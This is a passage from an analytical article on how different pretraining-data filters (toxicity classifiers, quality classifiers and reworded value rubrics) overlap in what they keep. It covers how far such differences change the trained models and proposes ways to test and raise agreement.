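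However, a common background doesn't guarantee agreement. Idahl and colleagues' small model is built on Alibaba's Qwen-3, but training it on labels for the specific task made it agree with Gemini-3-Pro more than Gemini-3-Flash did.

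## What different filters kept and removed in real data

Most of the agreement figures so far come from labels on small sets of texts. A few studies instead ran filters over the same web data and counted what each one selected. Most of these compared filters for different properties, such as educational value and informativeness, or toxicity classifiers trained on different examples, and none compared two versions of a value rubric. Filters like these should disagree even if each works perfectly, so their overlap does not estimate the overlap between two paraphrases of one rubric. The counts are still useful because they come from ordinary web pages, where scores bunch together and most documents have little to do with the property being scored.

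### Three toxicity classifiers on the same sentences

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, studied which people disappear from pretraining data when developers remove harmful text. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot and picked out the sentences that mention a person listed in Wikidata, a public database. They then ran three toxicity classifiers that developers have used on real corpora: Perspective, a Google scoring service; Profanity Check, an open-source package; and the FastText classifier from Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. For Perspective and Profanity Check, which return probabilities, they removed sentences that scored 0.8 or more. For FastText, they used the classifier's own hate-speech label.

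Perspective flagged 459 sentences, Profanity Check flagged 2,155 and FastText flagged 2,649. Profanity Check also flagged about 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, and FastText flagged 77% of them. Profanity Check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged.

| Pair | Flagged by both (approx.) | Share of the smaller set | Jaccard index | Highest possible Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
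| Perspective and Profanity Check | 413 | 90% | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Perspective and FastText | 353 | 77% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Profanity Check and FastText | 948 | 44% | 0.25 | 0.81 |

The share of one set that lies inside another is called containment. It ignores how large the other set is, whereas the Jaccard index divides by everything that either filter selected. If the smaller set has a items, the larger has b, and a fraction c of the smaller lies inside the larger, then

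J = ca / (a + b − ca).

Even when one filter flags everything another does, the Jaccard index of their flagged sets cannot exceed the smaller set's size divided by the larger's. Perspective flagged about a fifth as many sentences as Profanity Check, so their index could be at most 0.21, and the observed 0.19 is close to that limit. Profanity Check and FastText flagged similar numbers of sentences, so their index could have been as high as 0.81, but it was only 0.25.

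FastText and Profanity Check have a higher Jaccard index than Perspective and Profanity Check, but they disagree more about which sentences are toxic. Perspective and Profanity Check differ mostly in leniency. A developer who replaced Perspective with Profanity Check would still remove nearly everything that Perspective removed, plus about 1,740 other sentences. Replacing FastText with Profanity Check would restore about 1,700 sentences to the corpus and remove about 1,200 that FastText had kept. Reporting containment in both directions along with the Jaccard index makes it easy to distinguish these cases.

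Each classifier removed less than 1% of the mentions of people, so the two kept almost the same sentences. At such a low removal rate, the overlap of about 40% in what they removed is also far above chance. Under the normal model, two filters that each remove the worst 1% share 38% of what they remove when their scores correlate at 0.8. The two classifiers may therefore score sentences fairly similarly even though they remove mostly different ones.

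In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity classifier to match Perspective, because Perspective's rate limits kept them from using it to label billions of web pages. On 50,000 Common Crawl documents, the two classifiers' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.8, which they describe as high agreement. On 500 documents labeled by people, their classifier scored a toxic document above a harmless one 83% of the time, compared with 85% for Perspective. Even so, the normal model suggests that if each classifier were used to remove the most toxic 1% of pages, well under half of the pages removed would be the same. The estimate is rough, because most pages have toxicity scores near zero.

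### Whose sentences the filters removed

Disagreement among the toxicity classifiers was uneven. The table shows the share of mentions each filter removed for men and women from Western countries, the two largest groups in the study.

| Filter | Western men | Western women |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Profanity Check | 0.21% | 0.89% |
| FastText | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% |
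| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Profanity Check removed mentions of Western women at about four times the rate for Western men, while Perspective removed the two at nearly the same rate. The most commonly removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor, which was not among their five most common occupations in the unfiltered data. Much of the difference between the filters therefore probably comes from how strongly each reacts to sexual content.

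The two word lists show this more directly, because a reader can look up which words triggered them. The Shutterstock list, originally from an image library, most often matched terms related to pornography. The most frequent matches for the list derived from HateBase, a database of hate speech, included "slave" and "married to", and the latter presumably caught many harmless sentences about people's families. Both lists are meant to find harmful text, but they find different parts of it and make different errors.

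A developer using a rubric about respect could run into the same problem. If one scorer treats sexual content as disrespectful and another doesn't, the filters could keep the same share of the corpus but differ systematically in which people the remaining text describes. An overall Jaccard index would not show this, but a breakdown by topic or by the people mentioned would.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested two quality classifiers. They trained each on 50,000 documents from a trusted source and 50,000 random web pages, changing only the trusted source. The classifier trained with Wikipedia removed 15% of sentences, while the one trained with OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from popular Reddit posts, removed 45%. The Jaccard index of the two removed sets is therefore at most 0.33, which would require the stricter filter to remove every sentence the milder one did. For the kept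 sets, the index must lie between 0.40 and 0.65.

Neither quality filter removed toxic text effectively. Of the sentences that a toxicity classifier or word list had flagged, the Wikipedia version kept 90.5% (the paper also gives 93.5%) and the OpenWebText version kept 69.3%. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that quality is not a proxy for safety. Their figures support the stronger conclusion that, for text that mentions named people, both filters were worse than chance at removing toxic sentences. The Wikipedia filter removed 15% of all sentences but fewer than 10% of the flagged ones, and the OpenWebText filter removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of the flagged ones. The filters may have missed toxic sentences because much of this text is fluent prose about news or entertainment.

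### Two quality classifiers on one snapshot of the web

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, December 2024), an NVIDIA paper, has the largest published count of documents shared between filters. It ran two existing quality classifiers over a 2021 Common Crawl snapshot. The FineWeb-Edu classifier learned to rate educational value from a language model's scores. The classifier from DCLM, a general-purpose web corpus, learned to recognise text that resembles instructions for language models or popular answers on ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

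| Rated high quality by | Documents | Share of all selected documents |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers | 1,152,821 | 10.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu only | 4,022,294 | 35.4% |
| DCLM only | 6,184,540 | 54.4% |
| At least one | 11,359,655 | 100% |

The FineWeb-Edu classifier selected about 5.2 million documents, and 22% of them were also in DCLM's selection. DCLM's classifier selected about 7.3 million, and 16% of them were also in FineWeb-Edu's. The Jaccard index of the two selections is 0.10. Their difference in size explains little of this, since sets of these sizes could have an index as high as 0.71.

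Chance alone would have produced about half of the overlap. Across a wider set of 13 snapshots, the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated 8% of tokens high quality and DCLM's rated 11%. If those shares also hold for documents in this snapshot, DCLM's classifier would have selected about 11% of FineWeb-Edu's documents by chance. It actually selected 22%. Under the normal model, a 22% overlap corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.25 between the two scores.

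The source websites help explain many of the differences. The 20 sites that supplied the most documents to FineWeb-Edu's selection included Britannica, Wikipedia, NASA and several dictionaries. Only one of these, a dictionary, was also in DCLM's top 20, which included the blogging site LiveJournal, the film database IMDb, a fan-fiction archive and the *Wall Street Journal*. Both classifiers took more pages from WordPress blogs than from any other site, but DCLM's took 85,378 and FineWeb-Edu's 39,228, so more than half of DCLM's WordPress pages were missing from FineWeb-Edu's selection.

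Su and colleagues listed the 1,000 sites that contributed most to each selection and found 368 on both lists. That is a Jaccard index of 0.23, more than twice the index for documents. Two filters can choose different pages from the same sites, so site overlap overstates how much text the selections share and is weak evidence that the filtered corpora match.

Su and colleagues treat the low overlap as an advantage. To find more good text than any single classifier could, they scored each document with several classifiers and used its highest rating. This is reasonable when the classifiers recognise different kinds of good writing. It would be harder to justify if two scorers disagreed about whether a page was contemptuous, because one of them would be wrong.

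### One educational scale, two scorer models

The same paper contains a comparison much closer to the one a developer of value filters needs. Su and colleagues built two further classifiers by asking two language models, Mistral's 8x22B model and NVIDIA's Nemotron-340B, to rate the educational value of web documents from 0 to 5. Both models rated documents from the same sample of 460,000, and the researchers trained both classifiers with the same method and text-embedding model, so the classifiers differed only in the source of their labels.

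The classifier trained on Mistral's labels rated 9% of tokens high quality, and the one trained on Nemotron's labels rated 14%. The Jaccard index of the two selections is therefore at most 0.64, which would require the larger to contain all of the smaller. Su and colleagues do not report how much the selections overlapped, but the way they combined classifiers gives some evidence. They divided the documents into 20 equal groups by each classifier's score, then gave each document its highest group across three classifiers, the two above and DCLM's. A document is in the final top group if at least one classifier scored it in the top 5%.

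That top group held 12.6% of all tokens. If the two educational classifiers had picked the same documents, the group could have contained at most 10% of documents, 5% from those two and 5% from DCLM's classifier. So either the educational classifiers differed, or the selected documents were at least a quarter longer than average. High-scoring documents may well be that much longer, so the token share doesn't establish whether the two classifiers differed.

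If the selected documents have average length and DCLM's choices are independent of the others, a rough estimate is that the two educational classifiers share about 39% of their top 5%. The overlap would be higher if the selected documents are longer than average, and lower if DCLM's choices are positively associated with the others. NVIDIA has released both classifiers, so anyone with a sample of web pages could measure the overlap directly.

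Scorers might also agree more about educational value than about respect or cruelty. A page about photosynthesis contains visible signs of being educational, such as definitions and captioned diagrams, while contempt in a sarcastic review can depend on irony or on who is speaking.

### Three medians at once

*Edu-QuRating* filtered 322 million rows using median thresholds for factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure. 16.12% of the rows passed all three, whereas any one threshold alone would have kept half. The joint filter would also have kept half if the three scores had ranked documents identically, and 12.5% if they had been independent.

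The observed share is much closer to the independent case. For three normally distributed scores, the chance that all three are above their medians is

1/8 + [arcsin(r₁₂) + arcsin(r₁₃) + arcsin(r₂₃)] / 4π,

where r₁₂, r₁₃ and r₂₃ are the correlations between the pairs. If the three correlations are equal, 16.12% corresponds to about 0.15 each. Of the rows above the median for accuracy, 32% were also above it for both engagement and structure.

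These scores came from one small model trained on GPT-4.1-mini's judgements under three rubrics. The rubrics asked for separate properties, and the judge was supposed to rate each one independently, since a text can be accurate but dull. The low agreement is evidence that the rubrics worked as intended, but it is weak evidence about the effect of rewording any one of them. It is more relevant to a developer who splits "good values" into parts such as honesty, kindness and fairness and keeps only documents that pass on all of them. That developer should expect the share of documents kept to be much smaller than any single threshold would keep, and to depend heavily on how the parts correlate.

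The correlations are also lower because the scored documents came from a version of FineWeb-Edu, which had already been filtered for educational value. That filtering narrows the range of scores. Within this corpus, the correlation between the FineWeb-Edu score and the new scores ranged from 0.042 for lesson engagement to 0.326 for suitability for secondary schools. Under the normal model, if FineWeb-Edu had kept the top tenth of the web, a correlation of 0.326 inside it would correspond to about 0.64 across the unfiltered web, and 0.042 to about 0.10.

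In one run, the researchers mistakenly set the thresholds at the 41.6th percentile for accuracy, the 34.4th for engagement and the 69.6th for structure, and they kept the resulting corpus as a separate condition. This is a rare example of a filter whose cutoffs changed while its scores did not. If the three scores were independent, this filter would keep 11.6% of rows, close to the 12.5% for the intended filter, so comparing the sizes of the two corpora would not have revealed the mistake. But it would keep only 61% of the rows the intended filter would keep, a Jaccard index of 0.46. Because a change in cutoffs alone could alter the selection this much, any test of a paraphrased rubric needs to record every threshold.

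### Filters that largely agreed

Some filters built by quite different methods seem to select similar text. Parmar and colleagues compared a quality classifier with a perplexity filter on Common Crawl pages. They trained the classifier on 25,000 pages that people had labelled as high, medium or low quality. The perplexity filter measures how poorly a simple statistical model of word sequences, trained on well-written sources, predicts a page. High perplexity means the text looks unusual, as garbled text does. The two methods agreed closely on which documents were high quality and which were low quality, although the paper shows this in a chart and does not count the shared documents.

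The agreement is less surprising because the classifier and the perplexity filter measured much the same property. Annotators had to judge whether text was grammatical, coherent and complete, with no missing punctuation, for it to count as high quality. Such text would be easy to predict for a word-sequence model trained on books and similar sources. The agreement also covers only clearly good and clearly bad pages, while most pages in the study were of medium quality.

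The annotators' instructions included one rule about values, which was to label pornographic, profane or toxic text as low quality however well written it was. The quality classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier trained had no such rule and kept most toxic sentences. One line in the labelling instructions can therefore lead one "quality" filter to remove a hateful but fluent page that another keeps.

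Su and colleagues found evidence against this agreement when they tested a filtering pipeline based on one from Parmar and colleagues. The pipeline combines the perplexity filter with simple rules about punctuation, repeated lines and similar features. On 13 snapshots it removed 424 billion of 1,804 billion tokens, or 23.5%. This included 23 billion of the 127 billion tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier had rated high quality, or 18.1%. That is only slightly below the rate for the rest of the text, whereas a pipeline that agreed with the classifier about quality would have removed very little of the highly rated text. The rules may explain more of this disagreement than the perplexity filter does, since an otherwise excellent page of formulas or lists can break several of them.

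### Similar content without shared documents

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why different quality filters might choose similar text. The researchers built several filters, each trained to tell a small, trusted set of documents from a large collection of raw web pages. Each filter then kept the pages most like its trusted set. The trusted sets differed between filters and included question-and-answer data, general knowledge and mathematics.

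To compare the selections, Nait Saada and colleagues represented each document's content as a list of 384 numbers and plotted the results on a two-dimensional map. As the filters became stricter, the selections moved away from the raw web and towards common benchmark tests. Models trained on stricter selections were also generally more accurate on a benchmark of school science questions. The exception was the filter based on OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, where accuracy fell beyond a certain strictness. The researchers suggest that a strict version of this filter picks documents that are too specialised.

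Their explanation starts from what an ideal classifier of this kind computes. It ranks a document x by the ratio

p_trusted(x) / p_web(x),

where p_trusted(x) is how probable the document is in the trusted set and p_web(x) how probable it is on the raw web. Every filter in the study has the same denominator. All of them therefore favour documents that are unlike the bulk of the web, whichever trusted set they use. Nait Saada and colleagues find that the filters work mainly by removing poor text and that what they keep does not closely resemble the trusted set.

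A simplified calculation shows how much agreement a shared denominator can create. On a log scale, each score is log p_trusted − log p_web. If the log p_trusted values for two trusted sets are uncorrelated with each other and with log p_web, and all three have the same variance, the two scores correlate at 0.5 entirely because they subtract the same quantity. Under the normal model, filters that each kept the top tenth would share 32% of their documents, instead of the 10% expected by chance.

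In a value filter with a written rubric, the scorer rates each page against the rubric and doesn't compare it with the average web page. Any agreement between two scorers therefore has to come from the rubric and from what the models have in common.

Two filters with similar positions on the map may also have kept different documents. If one filter kept every odd-numbered article in an encyclopaedia and another kept every even-numbered one, both selections would sit at almost the same point, but their Jaccard index would be 0. Conversely, a few thousand unusual pages could shift one selection on the map even if the two shared nearly everything else. Nait Saada and colleagues studied the kind of text that filters select, and their method suits that purpose, but measuring overlap requires a list of document identifiers from each filter.

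## Whether models trained on differently filtered data differ

Models trained on two corpora with few documents in common can still learn the same things. If a developer draws two random 10% samples from a large web corpus, only about a tenth of the documents in one will also be in the other. But both samples have the same mix of recipes, news reports and arguments, so models trained on them should differ hardly more than models from two training runs on the same data. Low overlap between two value filters matters just as little if the documents kept only by one are interchangeable with those kept only by the other.

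### Random and systematic differences

Two filters may produce interchangeable training data partly because many web pages cover the same material. Thousands of pages explain photosynthesis, for example, so a filter can drop half of them and leave plenty. Filters whose scores correlate strongly also disagree mostly about borderline pages. If they disagree because of random scoring noise, the disagreement should have little to do with a page's topic or source, and the pages that only one filter keeps should resemble those that only the other keeps.

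The opposing view is that filters disagree systematically. A rubric worded to select "respectful" text favours court documents, while one worded to select "kind" text favours charity appeals. Su and colleagues' two quality classifiers selected pages from largely different websites. Models trained on the two selections would be trained on different mixes of subjects and attitudes, even if every page was good.

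The fraction of documents that filters A and B both keep doesn't show whether their differences are random or systematic, but counting documents by topic can. Suppose A keeps a million documents and 2% of them are court documents. Chance would move that share by only about 0.014 percentage points between random samples of that size, so if court documents make up 1% of B's corpus, the difference is systematic. With samples this large, almost any change to the rubric's wording will probably leave a detectable pattern. It is harder to tell whether the pattern is big enough to change the model trained on the data.

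Models trained on corpora that share about nine-tenths of their documents can still behave differently. When Tice and colleagues replaced the documents about AI, which made up less than a tenth of their corpus, their model made far fewer misaligned choices.

### One question in three wordings

*Large Language Model-guided Document Selection*, a 2024 paper by Apple researchers Kong, Gunter and Pang, describes the experiment closest to a reworded value filter. The researchers started with 878 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that another team had already filtered for quality. They gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which later models have long since surpassed, the middle 1,500 tokens of each of two million documents. The prompt asked for a yes or no answer on whether the snippet was "educational and engaging for a college student studying a STEM subject or the humanities".

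They then fine-tuned a smaller language model on these answers. It scored every document in the corpus from 0 to 1, and they dropped the lowest-scoring 75% or so, roughly the share the large model had rejected. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the remaining documents, and comparison models on the unfiltered corpus for the same number of tokens. On nine English benchmarks, filtering raised the average score of the 1-billion-parameter model from 48.63 to 51.41 and that of the 7-billion-parameter model from 58.72 to 59.93. The larger model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 29.98 to 35.51.

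To test the effect of wording, they wrote two more versions of the question: whether the document would help a student who was struggling with a course, and whether it would be educational and help a student understand course material. They repeated the whole process for each version with two sizes of labeller, training a 1-billion-parameter model each time.

| Labeller | "Educational and engaging" | "Struggling" student | "Educational and helpful" | Mean | Reported standard deviation |
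|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 50.05 | 50.86 | 49.90 | 50.27 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 51.41 | 51.34 | 50.96 | 51.24 | 0.24 |

Every model trained on filtered data scored higher than the model trained on unfiltered data, which scored 48.63. With the 70-billion-parameter labeller, the best and worst prompt wordings led to scores 0.45 points apart, about a sixth of the average gain from filtering with that labeller. With the 13-billion-parameter labeller, the difference was 0.96 points, nearly three-fifths of its average gain. Kong and colleagues conclude that more capable labellers are less sensitive to the prompt.

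Three wordings are too few to establish that the two labellers differ in their sensitivity to wording. If scores vary normally, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from three values runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate, which for the larger labeller is 0.13 to 1.5 points. Even if both labellers were equally sensitive, three scores each would produce a gap this large in the same direction about 18% of the time. The three printed scores for the 13-billion-parameter labeller have a standard deviation of 0.52, not the reported 0.57.

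Kong and colleagues report no repeat training runs, so their results don't separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs. They give two scores for the 13-billion-parameter labeller, 50.05 and 50.39, apparently for the same question. If both come from the same recipe, repeating it changed the score by 0.34 points, more than the standard deviation across wordings for the 70-billion-parameter labeller.

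Kong and colleagues also do not report how many documents the three selections had in common. Similar scores would be good evidence of interchangeability if the selections shared only half their documents, but no surprise if they shared nine-tenths. The wordings are not strict paraphrases either, since a lively essay on Roman politics could easily be engaging but of no use to someone failing a chemistry course.

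Changing the labeller had a larger effect than changing the wording. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered yes to about 98% of the sampled documents, and the model trained on its selection scored 48.13, below the unfiltered baseline. Giving the labeller five worked examples from the 70-billion-parameter model raised the score only to 48.80. The size of the distilled classifier also had a larger effect than the wording. With the 70-billion-parameter model's labels, an 85-million-parameter classifier led to a score of 50.72 and a 1-billion-parameter one to 51.41. That gap of 0.69 points compares with 0.45 between the best and worst wordings for the same labeller.

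### Three scorers for educational value

In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) changed the scorer model and kept the instruction fixed. Their filter, JQL, uses FineWeb-Edu's 0-to-5 rubric for educational value. They picked three models that ranked documents much as human annotators did: Google's Gemma-3-27B, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Each model scored up to 500,000 web documents in each of 35 languages. The researchers then used each model's scores to train a small regression head, a few layers that turn a document's embedding into a score. All the heads used the same frozen embedding model.

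The three language models ranked documents similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.83. The distilled heads agreed more closely, at above 0.87. The heads use identical embeddings, so they probably share many errors, and their continuous scores avoid the ties of a six-point scale. The heads agreed less with people than with one another, with a correlation of about 0.72 to 0.74, averaged over the 35 languages, on 511 documents scored by people.

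The heads differed considerably in leniency. Gemma's gave the highest scores on average, then Mistral's, then Llama's, so a fixed cutoff of 3 would have produced corpora of different sizes. Ali and colleagues instead set each head's cutoff at a percentile of its own scores.

For Spanish, Ali and colleagues trained one 2-billion-parameter model on the 30% of documents that Gemma scored highest and another on the 30% that Llama scored highest. They measured the probability each model gave to the correct answers on three benchmarks, which covered exam knowledge, commonsense sentence completion and school science. The results were "very similar", although the paper shows them only in a chart. Ali and colleagues concluded that a scorer's ordering of documents matters far more than its exact scores. Gemma often scored a document one point too high by human standards, but its ordering was among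 the best.

They do not report the overlap between the two Spanish selections, but it can be estimated from the correlation. Under the normal model, a Spearman correlation of 0.87 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.88, and two filters that each keep 30% of documents would share about 77% of what they keep. If that holds for Spanish, the experiment showed that replacing about a quarter of the corpus barely changed benchmark results. It is weaker evidence about stricter filters, or about rubrics on which scorers agree less, because half or more of the documents might change in those cases.

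A third Spanish corpus contained only documents that scored in the top 30% on all three heads, and it trained a better model than either single-scorer corpus. Ali and colleagues attribute the gain to the robustness of consensus. Stricter filtering may explain some of it, since under the normal model only about 20% of documents would pass all three cutoffs. In the main experiments, which covered 13 languages and always required consensus, raising the percentile cutoff from 60 to 70 increased the average benchmark gain over an older rule-based filter from 4.6% to 7.2%. A fair comparison would set a single head's cutoff so that it also kept 20%.

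### Quality classifiers trained on other languages

*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), a similar study, covers a larger change in the selected documents. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues trained classifiers to separate trusted text, such as exam questions and instruction data, from random web pages, then used them to pick the top tenth of French web text. One classifier learned from French examples, one from Nordic languages and one from Romance languages other than French. For each selection, the team trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 103 billion tokens.

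| Classifier's training languages | Spearman correlation with French classifier | Estimated shared fraction with its selection | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 100% | 40.9% |
| Nordic | 0.88 | 68% | 41.5% |
| Romance without French | 0.71 | 49% | 40.6% |
| No filter | | | 39.5% |

The shared fractions are estimates from the normal model, not counts. They are rough because most scores lie close to zero, so a correlation over the whole corpus may poorly predict agreement on the top tenth.

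If these estimates are about right, replacing half of the selected documents changed average accuracy by 0.3 points. Turki and colleagues found that changing only the random seed used to sample the classifier's training examples could shift French accuracy by 0.8 points. None of the gaps from the French classifier exceeds 0.8 points, and the gains from filtering are not much bigger. Keeping 15% of documents instead of 10%, with a classifier trained on many languages, raised accuracy by 1.5 points, so the share kept mattered more than the choice of classifier.

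Scores on some individual benchmarks differed much more. On a French pronoun test, the model from the Nordic selection scored 66.3% and the one from the Romance selection 60.2%. All scores on this test are multiples of 1/83, which suggests that it has 83 questions and that the gap is five questions. The benchmarks with the largest gaps may just be the ones with the fewest questions.

### Large models and unfiltered text

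Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, make a stronger case that the choice of documents matters little, at least for predicting text. They applied five standard filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, and the filters kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version for increasing numbers of passes over the data, and measured loss (prediction error) on three other collections of text.

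The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little computing power, but it beat all five filtered versions with enough training and models of at least 330 million parameters. Mohri and colleagues also added documents with their words shuffled. Given enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with them than without them, except when the shuffled text was eight times as large as the original sample. They expected the model to catch up in that case too. They suggest that large models still learn from which words occur together.

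If training on scrambled sentences can improve a large model, a different choice of blog posts would presumably do it little harm. However, the experiment concerns models that have more computing power than fresh data, and the result reverses for small models. It also measures only how well a model predicts text, whereas developers use value filters to change what a model tends to write. A model that predicts contemptuous text well has learned to write it.

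Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that some data could do harm, such as false statements that look like high-quality text, although they did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl. Fluently written contempt is more like those false statements than like shuffled words. Mohri and colleagues also cite work arguing that toxic pretraining data makes toxic behaviour easier to remove in post-training. If that is right, the documents on which two toxicity filters disagree might matter less after post-training.

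### What benchmark accuracy misses

Most benchmark questions have a right answer, and accuracy measures only whether the model prefers it. A model trained to predict text learns roughly how often each continuation follows a given passage. Suppose 90% of the relevant sentences in one corpus support the correct answer to a chemistry question, compared with 70% in another. Models trained on the two corpora both choose the correct answer, so their accuracy is identical.

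Questions about attitudes have no correct answer. If 60% of passages about people who claim benefits are sympathetic in one corpus and 40% in the other, models trained on them would lean in opposite directions. Even a change from 60% to 51%, which leaves the majority view the same, would produce more unsympathetic replies over thousands of conversations. Ali and colleagues' measure, the probability of the correct answer, is more sensitive than accuracy, but it applies only to questions that have a correct answer.

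An average over benchmarks can also hide changes in opposite directions. In Kong and colleagues' comparison of filtered and unfiltered data, the 1-billion model gained more than eight points on each of two school science tests but lost 1.6 points on a test of everyday physical common sense and 0.6 on sentence completion. Models trained on differently filtered data could therefore have the same average but different strengths. Two value filters might also agree about science pages but disagree about forum arguments, reviews and fiction, which these benchmarks hardly test.

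Several studies measure models' outlook instead of their accuracy, but none compares two versions of one filter. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classifies the political leaning of training documents and compares it with the models' stances on eight policy issues. It covers three model families that share no training data, which helps rule out a shared dataset as the only cause of the political skew it found. This fits the idea that models can pick up similar attitudes from separately built web corpora with no documents in common, though the families differ in much besides their data.

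*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for directions in models' internal activity that correspond to moral concerns such as authority and loyalty. Seven model families already had such directions after pretraining, and post-training changed them but did not create them. Their strength varied by family and was highest overall in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. If two models differed only in their filter, this method could detect changes in moral content before post-training obscures them. Comparing different families can't separate the effect of data from the effects of architecture and training method.

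A filter's influence may also show up in the text a model generates. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a small classifier to identify which of three web corpora a passage came from. It was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They then had three language models, each trained on one of these corpora, generate text from a single starting token. The classifier matched this text to the right corpus 89.2% of the time, so the differences between the corpora carried over almost entirely into the generated text.

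Some of those differences come from processing rather than the choice of documents. One corpus, DCLM, often has blank lines between sentences because of the software that extracted its text. In a comparison of two other corpora, removing formatting lowered the classifier's accuracy from 87% to 72%. Two value filters applied to the same web pages would share all such quirks, so their corpora would differ only in how much of each kind of text they contain. Mansour and Heckel note that classifying single passages works poorly in that situation.

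In one experiment, researchers took two models trained on known mixtures of sources such as books, code and Wikipedia, generated 2,048 passages from each, and estimated the mixture from a classifier's labels. For most sources, the estimates were close to the true proportions, so a model's output roughly reproduces the proportions of its training data. If a reworded rubric doubled the share of court documents, a model trained on the filtered data would probably write like a court document about twice as often when given no particular prompt.

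### A result that would show low overlap to be harmless

A cheap preliminary test uses the same kind of classifier on the two filtered corpora, before anyone trains a language model. Show it a document from either corpus with equal probability. If the filters share a fraction s of what they keep, a shared document gives no clue to its origin, so the classifier gets half of those right. Even if it recognised every unshared document, its accuracy could not exceed

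s/2 + (1 − s) = 1 − s/2.

With a shared fraction of 47%, the classifier's accuracy can reach at most about 76%. Accuracy near 50% on new documents would suggest that the unshared documents follow no pattern the classifier can learn, which would fit the interchangeability argument. Accuracy near 76% would mean that the filters differ consistently. Reading the passages it classifies most confidently would then show whether the difference is in topic, source or attitude.

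The decisive test is to train models on both corpora and compare their behaviour. The developer would need to hold the number of tokens constant and include three controls:

- a model trained on unfiltered text, to confirm that the filter changes the behaviour at all
- a model trained on a selection from a second run of the original rubric, to measure the effect of scoring noise
- repeat training runs with different seeds for every corpus

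Suppose the unfiltered model gives misaligned or contemptuous answers 40% of the time. If the original rubric lowers this to 22%, the paraphrase lowers it to 23%, and the rerun is equally close, low overlap has done no harm on that measure. If the paraphrase lowers it only to 31%, half of the filter's benefit depends on the rubric's wording. If all the models stay near 40%, the comparison is uninformative because the filter had no effect.

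A small difference between averages doesn't show that two models are equivalent, since a noisy experiment can miss a large difference. The developer should choose the largest acceptable difference in advance, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. Suppose the limit is 3 points and the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point. With three runs per corpus, the 90% confidence interval, the usual choice for this kind of test, extends about 1.7 points either side of the measured difference, so the measured difference would have to be under about 1.3 points.

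The questions also need to cover the subjects on which the filters disagree. If the paraphrased rubric keeps charity appeals and drops court documents, the test should include situations where someone needs help and others where someone has done wrong. A general personality questionnaire may miss such differences. Tice and colleagues found that filtering out discussion of AI, on top of adding text about well-behaved AI, made little difference to their models' scores on the Big Five personality traits.

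As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run this comparison for a value rubric. Idahl and colleagues have released annotations for more than three billion documents, which would make it much cheaper to build the corpora, but they had not trained a model on any selection when they published. The experiment would probably use small models to save money, and its result might not carry over to large ones. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, unfiltered text was the worst for small models but the best for large ones.

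## Ways to raise agreement, and a direct test of overlap

Until someone trains models on the data selected by two versions of a value filter, a developer who finds low overlap between them cannot tell whether it does any harm. Raising the overlap often takes fewer resources than training those models. The remedies remove different sources of disagreement, and some raise agreement without bringing the filter closer to what its author meant.

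### Rubrics that settle borderline cases

Two scorers given the same one-sentence rubric fill its gaps differently. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tried to fill the gaps in advance by writing a "constitution" for each category of harmful content. Each constitution contains worked examples, rulings on borderline cases and a list of the elements a text must have to count as harmful. The one for harassment is more than 300 lines long.

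They tested the constitutions on WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. For each of three categories, they took 200 conversations that an existing pipeline had flagged and 1,000 that it had not, then weighted the results to match ordinary traffic. Six models labelled every conversation twice, once using a one-paragraph definition and once using the constitution. The table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which a model's label for harmful intent differed from Claude Opus 4.6's, first with the paragraph and then with the constitution.

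| Model compared with Opus 4.6 | Harassment | Non-violent crime | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 → 0.7 | 6.2 → 1.4 | 1.5 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 → 1.0 | 10.1 → 1.6 | 2.7 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 → 0.4 | 7.2 → 2.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 → 5.9 | 19.2 → 5.1 | 5.6 → 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3 → 2.8 | 11.5 → 1.8 | 1.9 → 0.9 |

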